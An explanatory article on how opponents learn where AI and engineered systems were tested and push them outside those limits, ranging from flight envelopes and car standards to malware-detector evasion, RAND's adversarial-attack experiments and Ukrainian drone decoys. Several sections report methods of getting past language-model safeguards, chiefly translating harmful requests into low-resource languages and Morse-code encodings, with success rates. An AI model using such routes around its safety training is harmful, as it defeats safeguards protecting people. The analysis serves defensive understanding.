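# Adversaries who learn an AI system's tested limits and push it beyond them

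## What is a validated envelope, and why does an opponent change what it means?

A validated envelope is the set of conditions under which engineers have tested a system and shown that it works well enough. The edges of that set are the system's validity limits, which its maker may document and an outsider may find by experiment. The idea is old in engineering, but it matters more for artificial intelligence because a system that learns from examples has no full specification that an inspector could check line by line. The case for trusting it therefore depends largely on tests, each run under particular conditions. An opponent who learns those conditions can try to create different ones.

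The term "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads in which it can fly safely, and engineers usually draw it as a closed shape on a graph. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight maneuvering envelope* rule requires an airliner's structure to be strong enough "at each combination of airspeed and load factor" on and within the boundary. (The load factor is the lift on the wings divided by the aircraft's weight.) A wing that is too weak at even one of these combinations would fail the requirement.

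Test pilots approach the boundary a little at a time, a process that NASA (2026) calls envelope expansion. The agency's experimental jet, the X-59, is designed to fly faster than sound without a loud boom. Over the first half of 2026, NASA flew it faster and higher in steps. By June it had reached Mach 1.4, or 1.4 times the speed of sound, at 55,000 feet, according to Avioradar's *NASA’s X-59 reaches speed and altitude for future quiet supersonic flights*. Its first supersonic flight, at Mach 1.1, was just days earlier. The designers had planned for Mach 1.4, but until then nobody had flown the jet that fast.

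Carmakers call the same idea the operational design domain (ODD), the set of conditions in which they designed an automated car to work, such as types of road, weather, speed and time of day. Under the definition in *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), an ODD can also require or exclude certain traffic or road features. A pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft inside its envelope, but a driverless car has nobody to do that job. Koopman and Widen (2024) argue in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that enforcing the ODD therefore has to count as part of the car's own safety. The car may need to refuse a trip, and it needs an acceptably safe response for when an unforeseen event suddenly takes it outside its ODD.

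A language model's envelope is harder to define. The natural candidates are the languages and topics that developers covered in safety testing and the types of conversation they tried, such as a single question, a long role-play, or a task in which the model reads documents and uses tools. None of these has a gauge like an airspeed indicator. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, complained that general-purpose models had no defined operating envelope and had so many possible uses that their risks were intractable to assess. Khlaaf pointed out that aviation authorities approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements and have no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle.

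Khlaaf proposed borrowing the ODD from cars and describing an AI system's setting by its field of application, the people who use it or are affected by it, how data enters and leaves it, and several other categories. Without such a description, a developer can still accurately report how often a model refused harmful requests in English, but that rate is weak evidence about a language the testers skipped, especially if the model's general abilities reach further than its safety training did (researchers call this mismatched generalization).

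### Designed for, tested in, used in

A phrase like "the system's limits" can mean the conditions that the designers intended, the conditions that the testers covered or the conditions that the system meets in use. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) gives an illustrative case in which these differ. A machine-learning component used during takeoff is specified for speeds from a standstill to Mach 0.4 and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 on takeoff, so in operation the component meets speeds up to Mach 0.5. The engineers also have too little data from below sea level to train a model there, so the model covers only altitudes from sea level up.

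The specification therefore includes a range of low altitudes that were never tested, and real-world conditions include high speeds outside the specification. The three sets also need not be nested. Kaakai and colleagues note that engineers sometimes give a model a wider domain than the whole system needs, for robustness.

A bigger difficulty is that the list of quantities describing an envelope may omit one that matters. The takeoff envelope has two, speed and altitude. Suppose air temperature also matters and nobody put it on the list. On a hot day, the model can then receive a speed and an altitude that are both well inside the limits but still wrong for the situation. Kaakai and colleagues call such inputs "novelty" data and warn that monitoring in operation may not catch them, because if engineers had known what to monitor, they would have put it on the list. More generally, an input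 unlike the data on which developers trained or tested a system is called an out-of-distribution input. The hot day is a difficult example because it breaks none of the listed limits.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, asks for evidence that an AI system works safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". This is a reasonable request, but the declaration covers only the quantities someone thought to include, and an opponent has as much reason as an engineer to look for the ones left out.

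### Averages, and people who choose

Leahy and colleagues give an example of a safety target: fewer than one accident per million hours "when driven in daylight conditions on major highways". This is an average over all those hours, so glare, heavy traffic and roadworks count only in proportion to how often the car meets them. Some of those conditions may be far more dangerous than the average, and the car will still meet the target if they are rare enough.

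Car engineers reason similarly about conditions nobody has thought of. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built a complete safety argument for the machine-learning part of a pedestrian emergency-braking system in a simulator. In the standard process they describe, developers finish by estimating how likely a car is to encounter unknown scenarios that lead to dangerous behaviour, and accept the remaining risk if that likelihood is small enough. This makes sense when weather and chance decide what the car encounters, but the likelihood of a scenario is no longer stable when a person can choose it.

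An example helps here. All of its numbers are invented. A system fails once in 100,000 uses inside its validated envelope and once in 5 uses outside it, and ordinary use falls outside 0.1% of the time. The overall failure rate is then:

(0.999 × 0.00001) + (0.001 × 0.2) ≈ 0.00021

That is about 0.02%, or one failure in some 4,800 uses. When an opponent can choose the conditions, the system is outside its envelope every time and the failure rate is 20%, roughly 950 times higher, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

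About 95% of ordinary failures come from the small share of use outside the envelope, so a developer who looked at accident records would probably find the problem. The right fix depends on which rate matters. The table compares three improvements, again using invented numbers.

| Change to the system or its use | Failure rate in ordinary use | Failure rate when an opponent chooses |
|---|---|---|
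| None | 0.021% | 20% |
| Ten times fewer failures inside the envelope | 0.020% | 20% |
| Half as much time outside the envelope | 0.011% | 20% |
| Ten times fewer failures outside the envelope | 0.003% | 2% |

Halving the time a system spends outside its validated envelope nearly halves its accidents, which is good progress judged by the system's record. But the reduction doesn't protect against an opponent who can still create conditions outside the envelope at will.

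The factor of 950 depends entirely on the example's numbers and assumes that the opponent controls every use. Real opponents have limited reach, since they may need to be physically present, spend money, or have information they lack. But even a little control has a large effect in the example. An opponent who controls one use in a thousand nearly doubles the overall failure rate, and one who controls one in a hundred raises it about tenfold.

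The example also understates the risk in two ways. The failure rate of 1 in 5 is an average over everything outside the envelope, and an informed opponent would choose the conditions where the system fails most often. Failed attempts may also have little consequence for the opponent, who can then try again. If each try succeeds one time in five and the tries are independent, five tries give about a 67% chance of at least one success, and someone typing at a chatbot can usually make five tries.

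An opponent matters because it can choose how conditions shift. Early snow or a new kind of scooter on the roads arrives regardless of the system's weaknesses, but an opponent picks changes that exploit them and can time those changes for when a failure would do the most harm. An opponent can also respond to repairs. Snow stays the same after engineers train a car to handle it, whereas an adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes method.

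### What an opponent can do

An opponent can also disturb inputs inside the envelope. For example, somebody could alter a road sign slightly so that the car's software misreads it on a clear day, on an ordinary road and at a modest speed. Every condition on the maker's list still holds, but the figure of 1 in 100,000 is no longer reassuring, because it held for the signs that testers happened to use and is weak evidence about signs altered to cause an error.

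An opponent moves a system outside its envelope by changing the setting more thoroughly, for instance by asking a chatbot a question in a language its testers never tried. The figure for performance inside the envelope can still be sound, but the 0.1% no longer holds, because it described where ordinary use would take the system.

An opponent can hide such a move by spoofing, which means feeding a sensor or classifier false signals so that it perceives something that is not there or puts a real object in the wrong place. Kaakai and colleagues describe an accidental version, in which a scaling error turns an altitude of 20,000 feet into 2,000 feet. The model then gives an answer for the wrong altitude, and the input is hard to tell from a normal one. An opponent who caused the same error on purpose would put the system outside its limits while every reading stayed in range.

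The last option is for an opponent to leave the system inside its envelope but make it register that it has left. A carefully designed system then goes to its fallback, the action it takes when it registers that it is outside its limits, such as stopping, refusing or calling a human. Neither failure rate in the example changes, because the system has responded correctly to what it registered. The harm comes from the stop itself. Koopman and Widen recount incidents in San Francisco in which robotaxis that had halted themselves got in the way of emergency crews, with no opponent involved. Designing a system to stop more readily also makes it easier for someone to stop it deliberately.

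In practice, it can be hard to distinguish disturbing inputs inside the envelope from moving the system outside it. An altered road sign lies outside the envelope if the maker's ODD specifies undamaged signs, but inside it if the ODD specifies only daylight and dry roads. A maker could therefore make its test record look better by defining the envelope more narrowly, even though the car would still misread the sign.

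### How car safety standards divide the work

Different professions have traditionally handled accidents and attacks. As Khlaaf summarizes it, safety engineers try to stop a system from harming its surroundings, while security engineers try to stop hostile agents in the surroundings from harming the system. Car standards follow this division quite closely.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), known to engineers as ISO 21448 or SOTIF, covers hazards that arise from sensor limits or gaps in the specification, even when every part of a car works as its makers intended. An older series, ISO 26262, covers faults. ISO 21448 includes reasonably foreseeable misuse, and its introduction gives the example of a driver who stops paying attention while the car is assisting. It excludes cybersecurity threats and, under a separate heading, "deliberate actions that clearly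 violate the system's intended use", which it calls feature abuse. Together, these exclusions leave out nearly every opponent. Borg and colleagues read the standard the same way, so they left security out of their safety argument.

According to a table in the introduction to ISO 21448, attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities fall under a different standard, ISO/SAE 21434. ISO 21448 itself covers the effects of weather, other road users and roadside infrastructure, as well as foreseeable misuse by other people on the road. It is unclear which standard, if either, covers someone putting up a misleading board at the roadside. The board is part of the car's surroundings and nobody has broken into any software, but the act is deliberate.

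*Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), a joint standard from ISO and the engineering association SAE International, sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in a car's electronics, from first concept to scrapping. Its scope statement rules out prescribing "specific technology or solutions". People sometimes say the standard also leaves specific attacks out of scope, which is roughly right, though the scope statement doesn't exclude them. The text describes attackers as "abstract adversarial actors with malicious intent" and leaves each manufacturer to work out what they might do.

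Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack*, compared the two scopes and concluded that neither covered the safety of autonomous systems under sensor attack. The paper predates the current editions of both standards, but the current scope statements keep the same division.

Their conclusion is perhaps a little too strong. ISO/SAE 21434 defines a weakness as a "defect or characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour", and a camera's poor performance on altered signs fits that wording well enough, so a manufacturer can treat sensor attacks as a security matter if it wants to. The remaining gap is mostly in the handover between the safety and security teams. The safety team knows the conditions in which the car's perception fails and weights each one by how often a car will meet it by chance. The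 security team deals with opponents, for whom those weights are irrelevant. In the invented example, the safety team could reasonably accept a failure rate of 1 in 5 because the conditions occur only 0.1% of the time, and neither scope statement requires anyone to pass that finding to the security team.

The two kinds of work can be combined. Khlaaf argues that safety engineers can treat a threat as one more type of hazard, and Shimizu and colleagues did something close to that for a car with automatic emergency braking. They took 15 hazard scenarios from an ordinary safety analysis, matched them with published attacks on radar, cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and produced 102 attack scenarios to examine. The standards may also change, because ISO marks 21448 as due for revision and the British standards body BSI lists ISO/SAE 21434 as current but under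 review.

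## How do opponents find out where a system's limits lie?

An opponent can learn a system's limits by watching it work, obtaining a copy, querying it repeatedly, studying a similar model, getting leaked information or reading what the system's maker has published. The evidence for these routes is uneven. Criminals have tested malware against antivirus products on a large scale, but there seems to be no public case of an opponent who demonstrably read a published limit and then exploited it. Most other examples come from researchers acting as attackers.

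The American non-profit MITRE treats an attacker's access as a range in MITRE ATLAS, its catalogue of attacks on AI systems. The range runs from full knowledge of a model's internals, which allows a white-box attack, to access only to the physical place where the system collects its data. An attack made without knowledge of the internals is a black-box attack.

### Watching a system, or getting a copy

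Secrecy can do little to hide the limits of a machine that works in public. Anyone on the pavement can watch a driverless car, and doing so takes little more than time. Watching shows where a system stops or makes mistakes, but rarely why. Closer contact helps more. US Marines, for example, got past a prototype detection system after spending days helping engineers train it.

Published accident investigations sometimes also reveal why a system fails. In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board later published a second-by-second account of what the car's software did. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, uses the crash as a case study. Whenever the software changed its classification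 of an object, it discarded the record of where that object had been. It reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, so it never had enough history to predict a collision. Someone watching the car from the roadside could not have worked this out. Uber had changed the software by the time the board reported, so this particular limit was of little use to an opponent.

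Opponents can learn more from a copy of a system than from observing it from outside, because they can test the copy in private as often as they like. In 2019 Adi Ashkenazy and Shahar Zini of the security firm Skylight Cyber found a way to get malware past an AI detector made by Cylance. They chose the detector partly because it was publicly available, according to the technology site Packt Hub, and they exploited its bias towards a particular game engine. Their method worked on all of the top 10 malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a sample of 384, according to their post in the AI Incident Database. The CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) confirmed the flaw in versions from before 21 July that year.

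The two researchers had started by reading Cylance's public talks and patent filings, according to the ATLAS case record on the website PromptRiskDB. Such design information is useful for deciding where to look, but it doesn't state the system's limits. Cylance could have said less in public, but it could hardly have kept the product away from customers. A weapons maker can choose its buyers more carefully, but an enemy may still capture a weapon in the field.

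Zhang and colleagues tested keeping spare models as a remedy for theft. The developer splits the training data, trains several independent models, and replaces the one in use if someone steals it. But each model then learns from less data. Under a black-box attack, a model trained on all the data kept 18% accuracy, while models trained on a third of it kept 10–12%.

### Querying it repeatedly

The clearest evidence of real opponents probing for limits comes from AVCheck, a website where criminals could test their malware against many antivirus products before releasing it. The FBI took it offline in May 2025 with the Dutch and Finnish police. According to *AVCheck website used as an anti-malware detection tool deactivated*, by Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), criminals would disguise a program, check whether any product caught it, and release it only once none did. INCIBE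 cites the Dutch police as saying AVCheck was among the most widely used services of its kind. The Record reported that the Dutch police also called the disguising services that worked alongside AVCheck an "essential step in deploying malware".

Finding a system's limits doesn't cost much. *$500 в неделю — и антивирус ничего не найдет* ("$500 a week, and the antivirus finds nothing"; Antipov, 2026) describes sellers who rework other people's malware and offer a subscription that keeps the disguise up to date. Antivirus products use machine learning to varying degrees, so this is evidence about detectors in general more than about AI. But the method carries over to any system that returns an answer. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) describes attacks that use only a model's answers to locate its decision boundary (the line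 between inputs it classifies differently). With enough queries, an attacker can also build a working imitation of the model.

Repeated attempts also help attackers against language models. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) put 315 harmful requests to GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, in nine languages other than English. On average, GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 6% of the requests in any one language. An attacker who tried each request in all nine languages would have got at least one unsafe answer for 27% of them. If the attempts had been independent, the figure would have been at least 42%, so a request that failed in one language was more likely to fail in the others.

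Opponents can learn a system's limits by querying it even when its documents are withheld, because every answer reveals a little. A company that runs a model on its own servers can at least limit queries and look for suspicious patterns, but it can't do this when the testing happens elsewhere. For example, AVCheck let criminals test malware "without raising alarms", according to TechRadar's *FBI, Secret Service operation takes down AVCheck site used to test malware*.

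### Similar models, leaks and what inside knowledge is worth

An opponent who can't query the target may be able to practise on a similar system. In another ATLAS case on PromptRiskDB, researchers altered malware until it fooled a stand-in model they controlled, then tried the altered files on the real product, and most got through. This method, called a transfer attack, mainly requires computing power and suitable training data. MITRE's list of techniques, as copied in CIRCL's *MITRE ATLAS Attack Pattern*, also includes searching a target's published research, because it helps an attacker build a more realistic stand-in. Keeping details of the target secret makes the stand-in less accurate, but attackers can still start from public models and data.

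Secrecy ought to matter most against leaks, but no documented leak of a system's limits seems to be public. The nearest example is an exercise, PromptRiskDB's *Microsoft Azure Service Disruption*, in which a red team (people who attack a system to test it) had the target model and its data. The team prepared its inputs offline, checked them against the live service and then evaded the model.

RAND's study is the best public attempt to measure how much knowledge of an AI system helps an attacker. In its scenario, set in a near-future conflict, the US military uses AI to search camera images, radar images and intercepted speech for a valuable enemy asset, and the enemy uses a hiding attack to keep the asset from being noticed. In the first experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained a small image classifier to 73% accuracy and attacked it with five different levels of knowledge about it.

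| What the attacker knew | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the model's parameters | 65 | 8% |
| Training data and architecture | 63 | 10% |
| Architecture only | 58 | 15% |
| Training data only | 57 | 16% |
| None of these | 55 | 18% |

A complete leak gave the attacker an advantage of only ten points, and the attacker did severe damage without one. In a note, Zhang and colleagues call the advantage minor and expect it to vary from case to case. The test probably favored the attacker without a leak. It used a standard collection of small images, and they suspect the images were so uniform that the attacker's stand-in ended up very similar to the target. The attacker could also change every pixel directly, which in practice would require breaking into the military's network.

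### Why RAND judged many hiding attacks infeasible

Zhang and colleagues then tested the attack outdoors. They drove a Jeep around high desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet, with and without printed patterns designed to confuse object detectors. They assumed that the attacker knew everything about the three detection models. When they added the patterns to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero. The printed versions interfered with detection at low altitude, but above about 100 feet the camera could no longer resolve them and the effect disappeared.

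A real surveillance aircraft flies much higher and further away. Zhang and colleagues estimated that a pattern would have to be at least the size of a football field to work at such distances, which rules out hiding a moving vehicle. They added that even if the attack succeeded on 99% of video frames, a system processing 30 frames a second would detect the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds. That calculation assumes errors are independent from one frame to the next, which favours the defender, because successive frames look much alike and a pattern that works on one will often work on the next.

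Simpler methods often did better. In the audio test, a system identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82% of the time. A sophisticated attack that adds imperceptible static reduced this to 70%, while ordinary static reduced it to 56% and lowering the recording's sampling rate reduced it to 32%. The comparison is a little unfair to the sophisticated attack, which was built to fool transcription software. But that attack also required full knowledge of the model, and it stopped working when the researchers transmitted it by radio. The simpler methods had neither limitation, although a defender could detect them more easily.

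For radar, the researchers simulated placing small metal reflectors on vehicles. The reflectors cut a detection score from 57 to 32 out of 100, but retraining the model brought it back to 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which draw attention. Someone with a suitable radar transmitter might be able to deceive human analysts as well as the software, and would then have little reason to use a trick that fools only the AI.

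The study concluded overall that hiding attacks posed less risk to the US military than academic research implied, because of "high knowledge requirements and infeasible attack vectors". Its results support the second reason much better than the first. An outsider with digital access did nearly as well as an insider, and an insider with only a printed pattern failed at any useful distance. The high knowledge requirement applies best to the audio attack, but the study also noted newer audio methods that needed less knowledge and worked over the air in laboratories.

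All these tests concerned a model's internals, and knowing those is different from knowing its validity limits. Two of the three models in the desert test had learned from satellite images of urban and semi-urban areas, so the desert was outside the conditions they were built for. One of them often labelled the Jeep a building even with no pattern present. It still detected the vehicle as an object in most frames, and the lack of a "Jeep" category may have contributed to the mislabelling. Even so, an opponent who knew where the training images came from could have guessed that a desert was worth trying, without knowing any of the model's parameters.

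Zhang and colleagues advised measuring how leaked knowledge changes an attack's success on the models in use, and estimating the resources the enemy would need. They gave first priority to protecting parameters and training data, but warned that protection has its own drawbacks. This advice still looks sensible, but the figures date from 2022 and cover only a few models. The study also left out decoys and network intrusions. Smith and Ingram, at Sandia National Laboratories, cite it when they warn that academic attacks "may fail in real-world situations", and add that attackers who already have network access often have more practical options. They agree with the RAND study but report no new measurements, and no later public study seems to have repeated its experiment on leaked knowledge.

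### Has anyone read a published limit and then exploited it?

Published limits are free to read and can be quite specific. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a driverless car whose operational design domain (ODD) excludes heavy rain and construction sites. A reader also learns that a remote operator should take over, or the car should carry out a fallback manoeuvre, at the edge of the ODD. If the car fails to detect that edge, it keeps driving outside its ODD. An opponent could imitate roadworks more easily than heavy rain. There is no known case of someone using such a list to plan an attack.

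The closest candidate is a footnote about a language model's safety measures in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document first published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report* in March 2023. OpenAI wrote that it had tested the measures mainly in English and that they "have not been robustly tested for multilingual performance". As an example of an error, it described harmless text being wrongly flagged as hateful.

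In October 2023 two groups showed that attackers could exploit weaker safeguards in languages with little text online. Deng and colleagues machine-translated 15 harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report into 30 languages. ChatGPT's average rate of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in widely used languages to 55% in those with the least text online. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) got harmful answers from GPT-4 to fewer than 1% of 520 requests in English. The figure was 53% in Zulu and 79% when an attacker could pick the best of four low-resource languages. They needed no inside knowledge, and translation cost two cents per thousand characters.

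Within seven months of a developer publishing a limit, people who had read its report broke the model just beyond that limit. But they were researchers, and Yong and colleagues told OpenAI before they published. There is also no proof that the footnote gave anyone the idea, and someone typing a question in Zulu out of curiosity could have found the same weakness. Deng and colleagues say they did their work because most safety training research had concentrated on English. Yong and colleagues link theirs to earlier research on mismatched generalization and argue that bad actors would have found the weakness anyway.

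Sometimes a developer documents a limit because an outsider has already found it. In a later revision of the system card, OpenAI reports that GPT-4 would sometimes accept image requests in Morse code that it refused in English, and credits Shane Jones, a software engineer, with first identifying this in public.

Proving that an opponent used a document describing a system's limits would require evidence that they read it before the attack and chose their method because of it. System logs can't show this, since a harmful request in Zulu looks the same whether its author read about the weakness or guessed it. Seized computers or court testimony might, but opponents hide their preparations, and armies and companies have good reasons to keep successful attacks quiet. Some attacks also go unnoticed. If an attacker successfully hides something from a system, the defender has nothing to investigate,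 and a car that stops at fake roadworks may look as if it has responded correctly to real ones.

Many published limits are also fairly obvious. An opponent could guess that a camera struggles in heavy rain without reading the manual, so even one known to have read it might have acted the same way without it. The lack of a proven case is therefore weak evidence that publishing limits is safe, because the record would probably look much the same if opponents read these documents routinely. There is also no documented case to support the claim that publication has already caused attacks.

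## What does the military record show?

The clearest public case of people beating a military AI system because they knew how engineers had trained it comes from a friendly exercise. Deception in the Ukraine war is on a far larger scale, with roughly 2,000 decoy drones a month, but most of its documented effects are on radar, air-defence crews and drone pilots rather than on AI systems. Some field evidence indicates that camouflage defeats AI recognition, but it is thin, and much of it comes from people with a stake in the result.

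### Eight Marines against a detector

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a system that could sense people approaching a squad of soldiers in a city. *Four Battlegrounds*, a 2023 book by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, describes a test of one, drawing on the recollections of Phil Root, a DARPA official. A squad of Marines spent six days walking in front of the system to give it training data, according to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*. On the seventh day they played a game in which any Marine who could touch the robot undetected would win.

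Eight Marines tried to approach the system's sensor undetected, and it detected none of them. Two somersaulted for 300 metres towards the sensor. Two more hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole time, and another approached behind a fir tree.

These Marines knew the training conditions about as well as anyone could, because the model was trained on their own walking. They could work out what its training data lacked without access to its parameters. The somersaults show this most clearly. A box or a tree might hide somebody from a human sentry too, at least until it moved, but a person somersaulting across open ground is in plain view, so somersaulting makes sense only against a detector that has learned what walking looks like.

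The exercise had no control group, so it does not show how much the inside knowledge helped. A better experiment would have sent in a second squad that knew nothing about the training, and had some Marines simply walk up to the robot to confirm that the detector was working that day. There were also only eight attempts, and a detector that caught such approaches 31% of the time would still miss all eight in about one test in 20. Some of the Marines moved in pairs, so there were fewer than eight independent attempts.

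The story is also an official's recollection, retold in a book. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result was not indicative of what AI could do in 2023, and the technology has advanced considerably since. The anecdote shows that people who know a system's training conditions can sometimes act outside them using only a cardboard box, but not how often this works or whether it would work on a detector in service today.

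### A targeting test with no opponent

A US Air Force experiment shows a similar weakness, but nobody was trying to exploit it. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the original account from December 2021, reports Major General Daniel Simpson's description of a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from a different sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

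No opponent took part in the test. The Air Force itself changed the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles together, so it is unclear which change lowered the accuracy. Later accounts are less precise about what happened. In 2026 Air Force Times described the 25% figure as accuracy "in real conditions", although Simpson had described only a switch of data during a test.

Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence, which stayed at 90% while the program was wrong three times out of four. Many fallbacks trigger only when a system's confidence is low, so they would not have triggered here. An enemy can decide whether to park its missiles singly or in groups, though it can't easily choose the angle of an American sensor.

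Simpson blamed the training data, and armies do have trouble getting enough of it. Defense One pointed out that it is much easier to photograph pedestrians from every angle than Chinese or Russian missiles. Academic researchers have the same problem. *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026) describes a test of how well software recognises military vehicles under foliage, netting and other camouflage. Its real photographs include 24 training images for each of 15 vehicle types, but camouflaged pictures of only seven types. The pictures are close-ups from ground level, and most of the vehicles remain clearly visible. The test therefore mainly measures how well software can tell one type from another, which is easier than finding vehicles in a forest from a drone.

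According to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times repeated, Maven, the targeting and intelligence software that Palantir builds for the Pentagon, identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In the same data, Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, again with no opponent involved.

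### Decoys over Ukraine

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range drones, mostly versions of the Iranian-designed Shahed. Since 2024 it has sent cheap decoys along with them, mainly the Gerbera and the Parodiya. According to *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026), the decoys look enough like armed Shaheds on radar for defenders to treat them as threats. British officials quoted by The Washington Times (2024) said the decoys were meant to saturate or confuse radar and tire out air-defence crews.

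Colonel Yurii Ihnat of the Ukrainian Air Force put the decoys' share at half in February 2025 (Romanenko, 2025, *Ukrainian Air Force reveals tactics of Russian drone attacks on Ukraine*). By that October his estimate had fallen to 40% (Ukrinform, *Russians use about 60% of Shahed drones, 40% of decoy drones*). Counts for later months, based on Ukrainian military reports, come from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security's *Monthly Analysis Of Russian Shahed 136 Deployment Against Ukraine*, and the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung. The figures for the most recent week come from h.ua's *83% російських БпЛА знешкоджено за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026) ("83% of Russian drones neutralised in the week of 22–28 November").

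| Period | Drones launched | Share of decoys | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | not given | about 50% | Ihnat, in Romanenko |
| October 2025 | not given | about 40% | Ihnat, in Ukrinform |
| December 2025 | 5,131 | 38–40% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung; Anokhin |
| February 2026 | 5,059 | up to 37% | Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung |
| April 2026 | 6,583 | up to 34% | Institute for Science and International Security |
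| 22–28 November 2026 | over 1,900 | at most a little over 40% | h.ua |

These figures are rough. They all ultimately come from one side in the war, and the two estimates for December differ although they start from the same total. The last row gives only an upper limit on the decoy share, because jet-powered Shaheds made up almost 60% of launches that week and the rest included both decoys and ordinary armed Shaheds. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* put the decoy share at 35–40% in large attacks in 2026, so decoys appear to have fallen from about half of the drones to somewhat over a third.

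The decoys' main advantage was originally their price. Maurin puts a Russian decoy at under $10,000 and a Western surface-to-air missile at several hundred thousand to several million dollars, so a defender who fires such a missile at a decoy spends dozens or hundreds of times what the attacker did. Ukraine responded with small interceptor drones such as the Sting, which costs about $2,500. A defender who uses three or fewer Stings against a $10,000 decoy spends less than the attacker. This comparison leaves out crews and radars, and a decoy may cost well under $10,000, but the two sides' costs are still much closer than they were with missiles.

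*Interceptor drones down one in three Russian drones* (Romanenko, 2026) reports that interceptor drones accounted for about 30% of the drones Ukraine destroyed by the end of last winter. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) reports that they had destroyed more than 3,500 by May. Russia then switched to faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July, and the share that Ukraine intercepted began to fall. Ukraine had built a defence that worked well against propeller-driven drones, and Russia moved outside those conditions, though AI had little to do with this case.

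The gap was still there in late November. Ukraine shot down 77% of the jet drones in the week of 22–28 November and neutralised 91% of the others, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*. It did not shoot down 255 jet drones, compared with about 70 other drones that it did not neutralise. The 91% combines armed Shaheds with decoys, so shooting down a decoy counts as a success even though Russia built decoys to draw fire.

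The decoys have become more dangerous. Some carried up to 5 kilograms of explosives by the end of 2024, according to The Washington Times. Ukrinform's *AP*, a summary of an Associated Press investigation, reports that some carried live cameras. UNITED24 Media's *Gerbera Drone Was a Decoy* reports that in February 2026 Ukrainian forces found a downed Gerbera with a mount for carrying a smaller attack drone. A crew that correctly identifies a Gerbera can't safely ignore it, because the same airframe may carry nothing, a camera or a bomb. Better recognition would therefore help the defenders less than one might expect.

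Ukraine also sends decoys ahead of its long-range strike drones to help them get through the heavy air defences at the front line, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The strike drones cost about $200,000 each, while some of the decoys cost only a few thousand dollars.

### People, radar and classifiers

This is good evidence that decoys affect radar operators and the crews who decide what to shoot at. There seems to be no public evidence that Gerberas or Parodiyas have fooled a machine-learning classifier. After fitting real air-to-air missiles to a few Shaheds in late 2025, Russia has also put fake ones on some. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* says interceptor units will probably rush to destroy what looks like an important target, which would again be an effect on people setting priorities.

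The best-known decoys on the ground have drawn real weapons, but they are weak evidence about AI. In November 2023 a Russian Lancet attack drone hit a fake Su-25 aircraft at an airfield near Kryvyi Rih, according to The War Zone's *Ukrainian Su-25 Struck By Lancet Drone Was An Elaborate Decoy* (2023). In January 2026 another Russian drone flew some 200 km behind the front and hit a fake F-16. Euromaidan Press (2026) recognised the fake from the drone's own video, which showed drooping wings and an air intake of the wrong shape. Neither report describes AI choosing the target, and a human pilot could have seen the same video and struck anyway.

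Édouard Maurin served in a Ukrainian command post at Pokrovsk. One night in January 2025, he faked a radio call for help from a trench that Russian soldiers might have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out to check, apparently with a prisoner. Maurin argues that armies should now aim this kind of deception at automated sensing and classification as well as at enemy commanders. He has a commercial interest in the idea, since he now runs a company that makes decoys, but he calls the effect on classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

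Maurin also hypothesizes that any advantage over a classifier would be temporary. A new fake might work the first time, but a system trained on confirmed examples would learn to label it. Maurin further hypothesizes that the fake could still waste analysts' attention or computing capacity before the system rejected it.

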